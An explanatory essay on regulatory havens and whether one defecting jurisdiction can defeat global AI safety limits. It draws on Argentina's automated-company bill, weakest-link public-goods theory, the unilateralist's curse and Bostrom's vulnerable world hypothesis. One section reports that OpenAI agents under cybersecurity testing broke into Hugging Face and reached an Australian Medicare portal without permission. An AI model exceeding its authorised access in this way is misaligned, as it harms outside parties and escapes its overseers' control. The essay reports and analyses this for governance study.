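# Regulatory havens and defection from AI safety limits in a world of many jurisdictions

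## Regulatory havens and what is feared for AI

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by permitting what others restrict. Tax havens are a familiar example. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own power to make and enforce rules, so a province or a special economic zone can be a haven, as can a state. The fear about artificial intelligence is that if some governments restrict hazardous AI work, the work will move to places that still allow it, and the people the restrictions were meant to protect will be no safer. Some writers conclude that a world of many separate jurisdictions cannot maintain any limit on AI. Others regard the division of the world as a protection, and still others doubt that much AI work would move.

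### Argentina's offer

In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina announced a bill to create "non-human corporations". Writing in the Financial Times, he described companies that could run without human employees, in which robots or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". He declared Argentina open for business. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported on 3 July that he had already pitched the country as an AI hub, citing Patagonia's cold weather and energy supply.

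The bill itself was more modest. It is part of a general reform that would replace Argentina's 1972 company law. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an automated company as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The AI acquires no legal personality. The company holds the rights and debts, and it pays from its own assets for any damage its systems do to others. Corporate lawyers told CNA that such a company would still need a human administrator, who would have to supervise the AI's decisions. The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, which are companies that run on rules programmed into a blockchain. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that even these need a human legal representative and a human promoter with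 unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read article 14 less mildly, finding that the text sent to the Senate allowed a board made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. More than thirty civil-society organisations asked the Senate to remove both new types of company. They objected that a legal representative would be nominally responsible for decisions made by automated systems, according to C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs*. The country's main industrial association also wanted both types removed, and a judge and a prosecutor warned senators that the law cannot hold anyone responsible if it cannot identify a human being, as Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* recounts. iProfesional's *El Gobierno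 dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the government gave way in August and would require automated companies to name a responsible person.

In July the president's office said that no company or investment commitment was connected to the bill. OpenAI and a partner, Sur Energy, had announced a large Argentine data centre the previous October, months before the bill existed. Some entrepreneurs showed interest, and a lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires had received more than a dozen inquiries from them. But Lan Xuezhao, who invests in AI start-ups, told CNA that founders worry most about the supply and price of computing power, chips and energy, and that the bill alone was unlikely to turn Argentina into a hub. She added, however, that light regulation could become more attractive as American and European rules tighten.

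The company-law bill has also not yet become law. The government called Congress into extraordinary session for December 2026, when both chambers may debate only the matters on the government's list. El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira, el gobierno convocó* (2026) lists eleven items, which include a separate package of incentives for large investments but not the company-law bill. Argentina is therefore decent evidence that a government will propose a looser law to attract AI business and that critics at home can make it tighten the proposal, but very weak evidence that AI companies accept such offers.

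### Havens, defectors and races

Defection is a jurisdiction's refusal to adopt or enforce a limit that others keep. Argentina has not defected, because other governments have not agreed on any limit for AI-run companies that it could refuse. A jurisdiction can be a haven without defecting, since a haven needs only a difference in rules and some customers who care about it. Some defectors are not havens. For example, a state that rejects a limit on AI in order to build weapons for itself may have no customers, because it wants no foreign laboratories on its soil.

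Customers of a regulatory haven engage in regulatory arbitrage when they move an activity, or only its legal seat, to fall under laxer rules. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares this to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. He argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one country might likewise take their work to another, and that avoiding safety rules then becomes a competitive advantage. The mechanism is plausible, but Marwala names no developer that has moved, so his essay is better read as a statement of the fear than as evidence for it.

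Governments may respond to arbitrage with a race to the bottom, in which one jurisdiction loosens its rules to attract a mobile activity, a rival that is losing business loosens its own, and the first loosens again. Arbitrage does not always lead to a race, since the governments that firms leave may accept the loss. A government may also loosen its rules before any firm moves, because it expects firms to leave or hopes to attract them. Milei's bill was an offer meant to attract firms, made before any customer had committed. Milder forms of this competition also occur within countries. Texas and Utah, for example, have set up legal frameworks in which businesses can experiment with AI, and some of these frameworks may require closer human oversight at the start of a trial.

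### A seat, the work, the product

AI "moving abroad" can refer to at least three different events, and a government that wants to keep a safety limit needs a different response to each.

A company can move its legal seat by registering in another country while leaving its staff and machines where they are. This is most of what the Argentine bill offers. The seat determines which company law applies, who must sit on the board and whose assets creditors can claim, but a data centre is still subject to the law of the place where it stands. If the government there wants to restrict what happens inside, it can send inspectors, wherever the company is registered.

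A developer can move the work itself, along with many of the people, by relocating its machines or using machines elsewhere. Officials in the old location then lose the power to inspect, license or stop the work. This kind of move matters most to anyone who wants to limit how AI systems are built, and it costs far more than a new registration.

Finally, a company that has built a model abroad can sell access to it over the internet to customers in the country whose rules it avoided. That country then faces the hazards of the model's use but has no control over how it is built. It can still ban sales in its market or set conditions on them, which will hurt a seller who needs the revenue. This threat is much weaker against an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and there may be no seller to penalise.

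A single company can register in one place, train its models in another and sell them in a third. If a laboratory registers in Buenos Aires, trains its models in Texas and sells them in Paris, Argentine law governs its internal affairs, US authorities can control the training, and EU authorities can control the sale. The laboratory escapes a limit on dangerous training only if neither Texas nor the US federal government has one.

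### Why a host may not care

Some of the harm from an activity falls on people who have no part in it and no say over it. Economists call this an external harm, and here those people live across a border. A host government gains taxes, fees and jobs from the activity. If most of the damage occurs elsewhere, it has little reason of its own to regulate.

Suppose a hazardous AI project brings its host country $200 million a year but causes expected damage of $5 billion a year (the size of a possible disaster multiplied by its probability), spread evenly over the world. A small country that bears 1% of the damage expects to lose $50 million, so it gains $150 million on balance by hosting the project, while the world as a whole loses $4.8 billion. A country that bears 20% of the damage expects to lose $1 billion and would do better to forbid the project. In general, the host gains whenever its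 revenue exceeds its own share of the expected damage, however large the total.

Liability law can narrow the gap, since a company that must compensate foreign victims has a reason to be careful even if its regulator has none. The Argentine bill would make an automated company liable to such victims. But the company would pay only from its own assets, so one that owns $1 million could pay at most $1 million of a billion-dollar claim. The promoter of a decentralised organisation would have unlimited liability, but only for obligations at formation, which would not cover the shortfall.

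Distrust abroad may also restrain the host. In a United Nations University essay, Marwala notes that countries may hesitate to adopt technology from a regulatory system they do not trust. If a host's companies cannot sell abroad, it collects less in fees. This pressure affects products that need foreign buyers, but not a project whose owners want the system for their own use.

### How developers make frontier AI, and what a limit could restrict

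Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. To build one, a developer needs compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. The developer installs many thousands of these chips in data centres, with fast connections so that they can work on one calculation, and needs a large, steady supply of electricity to run and cool them. It also needs engineers and researchers who know how to keep the calculation running and what data to feed into it.

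The developer then trains the model, which begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are not yet useful. The chips repeatedly process large amounts of text and other data, measure how badly the model predicts them, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In further training, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces the behaviour that succeeds. Staff test the model during and after training, often by letting it act as an agent with access to tools. Training produces a file of parameters. Copying this file costs almost nothing compared with the training run, and one copy runs on a small fraction of the chips used for training.

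A global safety limit, meaning a rule intended to hold everywhere, could apply at any of these stages. Governments could forbid training runs above a stated amount of compute, or license them on condition that the developer passes certain tests and keeps the parameters secure. They could require approval before a laboratory gives a model access to the internet, even for internal tests. They could forbid the publication of parameters for models with a specified dangerous ability, or leave development unregulated and license only the sale of models. They could also restrict training indirectly by limiting who may buy chips in large quantities.

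What a defector would have to do depends on the stage of AI development that a limit covers. It would need chips, electricity and people to get around a limit on large training runs, but only one copy of the model file and a place to post it to get around a limit on publication.

### Harm before release

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that importing countries cannot protect themselves by regulating AI only at the point of sale and leaving each host country to oversee its own laboratories.

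From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation carried out an attack in which they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for the public. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule about sales would not have covered the attack, which no customer had requested.

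OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, so the break-in is better evidence about escape from a laboratory than about national borders. The other incident did cross a border, as OpenAI's agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A law on which AI products companies may sell in Australia does nothing to stop an overseas developer's agent from entering Australian systems without permission.

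The two incidents show that the external harm in the invented example above has real counterparts, at a stage when only the authority where the work is done can prevent it. Neither incident took place in a haven, and neither shows that lax rules make such events more common.

### Where the opinions part

One view is that safety from dangerous AI is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant sets the level of safety for everyone. On this view, a limit that covers all but one jurisdiction is worth little. A second view is that many jurisdictions are safer than one authority, because an authority strong enough to bind the world could be wrong or abuse its power, and people would have nowhere to escape it. A third view is that competition between jurisdictions need not lower standards, because firms may want good rules, good courts and access to rich markets more than they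 want permission to be careless.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether restricted activities move and, when they do, whether the work itself moves or only the company's legal registration. If the work stays, there is much less reason to fear havens. Even if other industries have moved, frontier AI may be unable to follow, because its chips, power and staff are hard to assemble in a new place. That protection lasts only while dangerous systems remain expensive. A limit that holds for ten years because few can afford to break it may still be well worth having, so a defender of the first view has to say how soon the cost will fall.

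It also matters which state defects. A small state seeking fees depends on foreign chips and foreign customers, and other governments can put pressure on both. A great power with its own chips and its own reasons to want the technology is less exposed to such pressure, and the comparison with regulatory havens may not fit it.

It remains unclear whether the members of an agreement can bind jurisdictions that have not joined. Marwala proposes that developers keep auditable records of how they train and test their models, and that governments require these records as a condition of market access. This would give members some influence over laboratories abroad that want to sell to them. But the agents that reached the Medicare portal did not arrive through a sale, and to prevent similar incidents members would need influence over the laboratories' work itself.

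## The view that one defecting jurisdiction is enough

If one defector can defeat a limit on AI, a ban that 199 governments keep achieves almost nothing once the 200th refuses it. One defector is enough only if safety is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful jurisdiction determines how safe everyone is. Economists have studied when separate efforts combine this way and how people behave when they do.

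### Sum, minimum and maximum

A public good benefits everyone in a community, including those who did not help to pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available to the community is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. If x₁ is the first member's contribution, x₂ the second's, and so on up to n members, the amount X that the community enjoys can take any of these forms:

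- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Dikes can illustrate all of them. Suppose three islanders are willing to build to heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres. If they pile their earth on one short dike across an inlet, the heights add up and the dike holds back 6 metres of water. If each builds a separate stretch of a ring around the island, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the ring protects them only up to 1 metre. If each builds a complete ring, one inside another, the tallest ring keeps the centre dry up to 3 metres. The ring with separate stretches is Hirshleifer's example, set on an imaginary island called Anarchia. Brooks retells and criticises it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*.

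The same forms occur in public health. Hospital beds in an epidemic are a summation good, because each bed adds to the total. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because an infection that survives in one country can return to the rest. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot good, because other countries can use the best one any laboratory finds.

A limit on hazardous AI has the weakest-link form if a dangerous system in any one place can hurt people everywhere. Hirshleifer's main result is mildly encouraging for such cases. He showed that communities fall short of the ideal amount of a public good by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. Islanders who neglect their stretch of a ring of dikes get flooded along with their neighbours, so they have more reason to contribute than they would to a shared pile of earth, where they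 would still benefit from the neighbours' work.

Brooks reproduces a small textbook game that shows the incentive precisely. Each of two players can contribute 1. If both contribute, each receives 2 and comes out 1 ahead. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Each player does best by doing what they expect the other to do, so mutual trust is enough to keep both contributing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play games of all three types and found strong support for the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

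The encouraging result depends on the players having similar stakes. In the earlier invented example, the small host country gains $150 million a year from its hazardous project, even after subtracting its own share of the expected damage. It prefers to defect even when certain that everyone else will comply, so more trust would not change its choice. One such player is enough to spoil a weakest-link good for all the others, however well aligned their own incentives are.

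### What smallpox shows

Weakest-link problems are sometimes solved, even when some participants start out badly placed. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* applies Hirshleifer's three forms to goods that whole countries supply, and his paper *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) analyses the most famous success, the eradication of smallpox. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. According to the Center for Global Development, the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after two years of surveillance and searching.

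Barrett asks why eradicating smallpox was hard when the benefits to the world exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1 and theory suggested that free riding should not be a problem. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and raising the money proved difficult. Donors gave $98 million, while the countries that still had smallpox spent $200 million. The Center for Global Development calculates that the United States saves the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against the disease or treat it. Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* cites his earlier 2003 paper, which noted that most eradication campaigns had failed and that smallpox was the only success until then.

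The weak links in the smallpox campaign were mostly poor countries with other problems. *Towards the endgame and beyond* recounts that famine was a much bigger problem in Ethiopia than smallpox, which circulated there in a mild form. Such a country could contribute to eradication if it received money and vaccinators. An AI haven, by contrast, would be able to comply with safety limits but unwilling, because it would earn income from the dangerous activity.

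Other governments could still pay the host country to comply. In the hypothetical example, a little over $150 million a year would make the host better off complying, and the rest of the world expects to lose $4.95 billion a year if it does not. Paying would be well worth it for the other governments, but it might encourage more countries to threaten to become havens to collect the same payment. Smallpox eradication did not have this problem, because no country had reason to cultivate the disease in the hope of a subsidy.

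Barrett's book has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, or agreements about what states should not do. Eradicating a disease requires action from every country where it survives, whereas a limit on AI requires every country to refrain from an activity. Countries incapable of that activity comply without effort, so how easily the limit breaks depends on how many jurisdictions could break it.

### The chance that somebody defects

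Suppose n jurisdictions could host a hazardous activity, and each keeps to the limit with probability q over some period, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is qⁿ, so the chance that at least one defects is 1 − qⁿ.

With q = 0.99 and 200 jurisdictions, roughly the number of states in the world, the chance of at least one defection is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The limit will probably fail even though each government is almost perfectly reliable. If only five jurisdictions could host the activity, the chance would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The table gives the chance for other values.

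| Capable hosts | Each keeps the limit with probability 99.9% | With probability 99% | With probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |

For 200 capable hosts to be as safe as five hosts that each have a 1% chance of defecting, each of the 200 would need a chance of about 1 in 4,000. It is hard to imagine diplomacy achieving this. Reducing the number of capable hosts looks more promising, and that number matters far more than the number of states. A country with no advanced chips and an unreliable electricity grid can refuse to sign any agreement without changing the risk from large training runs.

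Defection can still be likely when only a few jurisdictions can host the most capable systems. If five jurisdictions each have a one-in-three chance of defecting, the chance that at least one does is again about 87%. Those few may also have the strongest reasons to want such systems, in which case it is far too optimistic to assume that each has a 99% chance of complying.

The risk of defection also accumulates over time. If each of five hosts has a 1% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance of at least one defection is about 5% in the first year, 40% over ten years and 63% over twenty. The number of possible hosts will also grow, because more jurisdictions can afford a given system as it becomes cheaper to build. A defender of the one-defector view can therefore accept that only a few places matter today and still expect the limit to fail later.

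### The most optimistic judge decides

Defection can occur even when every government cares about the common good, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for the group, but each must estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and their estimates contain errors. If the action is in fact harmful, one member who badly overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

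In their model, each agent's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent wrongly judges the action to be good about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with twenty it is about 97%. These figures come from the same formula as before, with q = 0.84. The average of the twenty estimates may be nearly right, but the action goes ahead if even one of them is positive.

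"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a hypothetical case in which each of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. The paper also gives a real case in which the unilateral actor was not a state. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at an American magazine, The Progressive, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was itself dangerous.

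Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of such a group become more reluctant to act alone. An agent about to act should treat everybody else's apparent judgment that the action is bad as evidence that its own estimate is too high. In one version of the model, two agents should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents only if it exceeds 1. The group can also pool its information or hold a majority vote. Deferring to national law works within a country, but it recreates the problem between countries, because the activity will tend to go ahead under the government with the most favorable view of it. Officials in an AI haven may therefore be acting on a sincere belief that other governments have exaggerated the danger, rather than out of greed.

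The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement, because any member of the group can block it. The philosophers' examples are treaties that take effect only after all signatories have ratified them, and the veto in the UN Security Council. A global limit on AI that needed unanimous consent would face both problems. The most sceptical government could block the limit, and if it came into force anyway, the most optimistic government could break it.

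It is uncertain how strongly the curse applies to governments. The model treats their errors as independent, but officials in different capitals read much of the same research and talk to the same experts, so twenty governments may make far fewer than twenty independent judgments. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also points to a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that their principle would not clearly have improved matters in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They suggest that people in earlier ages may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, and that the curse happened to offset this. That is possible but hard to check. The concession weakens their argument less for irreversible disasters, because later successes cannot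 make up for one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) presents the most ambitious version of the one-defector view. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck rather than careful policy.

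As an example of a black ball, he imagines that anyone could make an atomic bomb by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In this scenario, governments could try to suppress the knowledge, but other scientists would rediscover it, and governments could not remove all glass, metal and batteries from the world. Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, some would do it.

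Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one, and it has three features:

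- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

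He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Which vulnerabilities involve states

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and a single defecting jurisdiction has a different role in each.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can bring it about, as with the easy bombs. States matter here because they police the private people who pose the danger. Bostrom states the one-defector view in its purest form for this case. If one malicious release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, he argues, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery to prevent it. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but adds that it might be well run in other respects. A state that valued privacy too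 highly to watch its citizens closely enough could be a haven without having tried to attract anybody.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, are able to cause devastation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a world in which nuclear weapons favour whoever strikes first. There may be as few as two such actors, and persuading one of them to behave differently could help a great deal. Bostrom also puts a possible race to build superintelligent AI in this category. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

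In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a more severe version of global warming, so one defector makes almost no difference. A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident, and that even well-coordinated actors would have decided to go ahead with. An example would be a particle physics experiment that unexpectedly destroyed the planet. No single government would be more to blame than the others, and a limit would help only if somebody had recognised the danger.

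The claim that one defector is enough therefore fits at most two of Bostrom's types. In Type 1, the defector is a territory with inadequate policing, such as one where amateurs could use an AI system to help them make a pathogen. In Type 2a, it is a power that does the damage itself, for example through a reckless national AI programme. Ordinary havens, which want fees from foreign companies, could contribute to either. Bostrom mentions them only in a note about laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, where he observes that bad actors could seek out places with laxer rules because safeguards are not coordinated globally.

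### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. He thinks halting technological development altogether would be unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though he favours slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Changing people's motives would do little against small groups. He estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because very few such people would be enough if the technology were sufficiently destructive.

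That leaves preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates how far the policing might have to go by describing a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, such a system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of its economic output. Policing alone would not deal with states that refuse to introduce it or are themselves the danger, so he also wants global institutions strong enough to compel them. He notes that a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would also be enough.

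Bostrom admits that both remedies could help tyrants, and he deliberately leaves open whether they would do more good than harm overall. Defenders of many jurisdictions regard the danger of a global enforcer as their strongest argument. But Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball is in sight, because building a surveillance system takes years and negotiating a treaty can take decades, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He cites the Cold War, when both sides accepted that they could be annihilated at any time, yet managed only limited arms reductions even though disarmament would have saved trillions of dollars.

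The nuclear record also supports a less pessimistic reading. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons, no non-state group was believed to have any, and nobody had used one in war since 1945. Treaties and efforts against proliferation had helped, as he acknowledges, although several states had defected from any conceivable norm against possessing the weapons. An imperfect limit evidently did some good. Bostrom would reply that fissile material happened to be hard to make. That is true, but it is again a point about the number of capable hosts.

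### When defections depend on each other

The 87% figure assumes that governments decide independently, and they do not. At one extreme, 200 governments that each have a 1% chance of defecting might all defect in the same circumstances, such as after a war or a scientific breakthrough. The chance of any defection would then be only 1%, but if one government defected, they all would, and the limit would collapse completely.

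An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 90% chance of calm times, in which each government defects with probability 0.1%, and a 10% chance of a crisis, in which each defects with probability 9.1%. Each government's overall chance of defecting is still 1%, but the chance that at least one defects falls from 87% to about 26%. The limit is therefore less likely to be broken, but in a crisis more governments would break it, about 18 of the 200 on average.

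Dependence between governments' decisions can also make a haven more likely. When most jurisdictions forbid an activity that someone still wants to do, the remaining hosts can charge more for permitting it, so each government that joins the agreement increases the temptation for those outside. If one government always stepped in when another refused, a haven would be certain to exist, even if each government had only a small chance of becoming one. This seems a plausible description of small states that compete for fees, which suggests that 87% could be too low for them.

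With five capable hosts, the result depends little on whether they decide independently. If each has a 1% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one does is between 1% and 5%. Independence is the most fragile assumption in the calculation, but it distorts the result most when there are many hosts, so the case for keeping the list short holds even if the assumption is wrong.

### When harms add up

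Some harms from AI do not have the weakest-link form. If many companies use AI to send fraudulent messages, the total damage depends roughly on how many messages they send. If a jurisdiction responsible for 0.5% of the fraud refuses to act, the other jurisdictions can still secure 99.5% of the benefit. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, makes a similar point about climate change, noting that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. It would be a mistake to delay an agreement on such harms until every government has signed.

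The reply is that a haven can grow. If the fraudsters driven out of 199 jurisdictions all move to the 200th, its share of the fraud rises from 0.5% towards 100%, and the total may barely fall. One haven therefore adds little to an additive harm only if the activity is hard to move or the haven has limited room for it. The activities that cause additive harms may also be the easiest to move, since online fraud needs little more than an internet connection and rented computers, while a large training run needs a data centre.

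Additive problems also become serious when the defectors are numerous. Anomaly recounts Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, which left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances succeeded. Once enough countries had joined, it imposed trade sanctions on those that had not. Anomaly adds that cheap substitutes existed for the substances Montreal restricted, so the sanctions were not the only reason for its success.

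### When defence can protect everyone

If somebody can build a defence that protects the whole world, safety depends on the best effort rather than the worst. Suppose a defector's AI finds flaws in widely used software, but a better system elsewhere finds them first. One competent group can publish repairs that protect everyone who installs them, including people in countries that contributed nothing. The defector then loses much of its power to do harm.

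Jurisdictions may be able to protect themselves without a shared defence, though at greater expense. Brooks raises this objection to the original story of Anarchia. He imagines a square island divided equally between two owners, each with a coastline equal to two sides of the square. If one owner refuses to build a dike, Hirshleifer's account implies that the other should give up, since the sea will come in from the neglected half. But the careful owner can also build a dike along the boundary between the two properties. He then needs three side-lengths of dike instead of two. If the other owner later protects his half too, the island will have five side-lengths of dike, where four would have been enough with cooperation.

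By analogy, Australia could strengthen the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agents reached, whatever other governments do about the laboratories in their countries. Every country would duplicate some of this work, and poorer ones might not be able to afford it. Such national defenses might also fail. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic study of the response to COVID-19, observes that individual efforts may not be enough to control an outbreak even in wealthy European countries, and that one country can harm all the others by relaxing its measures. A pathogen made with the help of an AI system would pose the same problem, and computer security would not stop it from spreading.

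Hirshleifer's result implies that the world tends to get too little shared defence, because under the best-shot rule each country is tempted to wait for another to do the work. Still, Anomaly notes that a state will build a system to deflect asteroids by itself if its own benefit exceeds the cost, and a large country with much to lose from cyberattacks has a similar reason to pay for repairs. Shared defences must also be ready before an attack. Bostrom warns that for some technologies, possibly including nuclear weapons, no adequate protection may exist, and he thinks deterrence would fail against people who do not mind dying.

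### What a limit is worth if it will eventually fail

A defender of the one-defector view can grant most of these objections and still insist that at least one kind of AI system will be cheap, catastrophic and impossible to defend against. For such a system, a single unpoliced jurisdiction would be enough, but a limit with a gap in it could still be useful until the first defection. If each host has a 1% chance of defecting every year, the average wait for the first defection is about 20 years with five hosts and little more than one year with 200.

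Bostrom himself recommends partial measures, such as better screening of laboratory staff, and argues that delaying a dangerous capability by even one month could matter if every month without an effective defence carries a significant risk. A government that accepts his account of the danger has reason to support an imperfect limit if somebody uses the time to build defences or reach a better agreement. A good deal of that work could be done in twenty years, but probably not in one.

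## The view that many jurisdictions are safer than one authority

Defenders of a divided world see each additional jurisdiction as another place where a good rule can survive when others fail, whereas proponents of the one-defector view see it as another place where a limit can break. The defenders make four separate arguments against a single authority: it can make the same mistake for everyone, an interest group can capture it, it can become a tyranny that nobody can flee, and if everyone lives under the same rule, nobody finds out whether a different one would work better.

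### One mistake for everyone

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* (1997), imagines a coast with several fisheries, where any change of rules has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If one agency governs the whole coast, one change in ten fails everywhere. If three independent authorities make their own rules, each still fails one time in ten, but all three fail together only one time in 1,000. (Ostrom's essay gives 1 in 100, which is the figure for two authorities.)

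The gain grows quickly with the number of authorities. If each authority has a 0.2 probability of getting a rule about a hazardous technology badly wrong, the probability that five independent authorities all get it wrong is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

Dividing power among several authorities changes how failures are distributed, but it does not make the average government wiser. If each authority has a 20% chance of adopting a bad rule, a person's chance of living under one is 20% whether there is a single authority or five with equal populations. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares political power to money divided among investment managers. Using more managers leaves the expected return the same but makes the total less volatile. He therefore expects centralised states to include both striking successes and disasters, and gives Lee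 Kuan Yew's Singapore and Idi Amin's Uganda as examples.

When one part of the world fails, the others can still provide help and examples. Sah also points out that some damage persists once a society falls below a threshold, as when a country ruins its credit and investors stay away for years. If a global failure would cross such a threshold and a local one would not, five authorities are safer than one even if they are no more competent.

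### Shared advisers and copied laws

The figure of 0.00032 assumes that the authorities make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that with probability c all five follow one shared source, which is itself wrong 20% of the time, and that otherwise each decides alone. The chance that all five err is then:

0.2c + (1 − c) × 0.00032

In this model, c is also the correlation between any two authorities' errors. With c = 0.1, the chance that all five err is about 2%, more than sixty times what it would be if their errors were independent. With c = 0.5, it is 10%. Adding governments barely helps. With c = 0.1, even 200 of them would all err 2% of the time, because that is how often they would all follow the shared source when it was wrong.

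Jurisdictions often draw on the same sources. Small states copy the laws of larger ones because drafting their own is expensive, and a multinational company makes the same case to every ministry. In March 2021 Germany, France, Italy and Spain all suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on the same day, after reports of rare blood clots. They were reacting to much of the same evidence, so acting together was not necessarily an error, but they clearly did not make four independent judgments. The judgments of frontier AI regulators would probably be no more independent, since only a few companies know how the most capable models work.

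### How many failures the harm requires

Whether the five authorities are safer than one depends on how many must fail to cause harm. A single authority would err 20% of the time. The chance that all five err is 0.03%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Diversity therefore greatly reduces the risk if every jurisdiction must fail, but greatly increases it in a weakest-link problem, where one failure is enough. Some harms require several failures but not all five. The table gives the chance of harm with five authorities, depending on how many must fail.

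| Failures needed | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 63% | 44% |
| 2 | 26% | 26% | 23% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 7.2% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10% |

Five authorities are safer than one if harm requires at least three of them to fail, but less safe if one or two failures are enough. The difference shrinks in both cases as their failures become more correlated, and if all five always fail together, having five is no safer or riskier than having one.

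How many regulators must fail before AI harms the whole world depends on the kind of harm. If a country adopts a bad rule about AI in medical diagnosis, its own patients suffer, and the whole world suffers only if every country adopts the same rule. Likewise, a foolish ban deprives humanity of a useful system only if no jurisdiction permits the system. But if a laboratory loses control of an agent that can copy itself across the internet, one regulator's failure may be enough to harm everyone.

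### One permission or several

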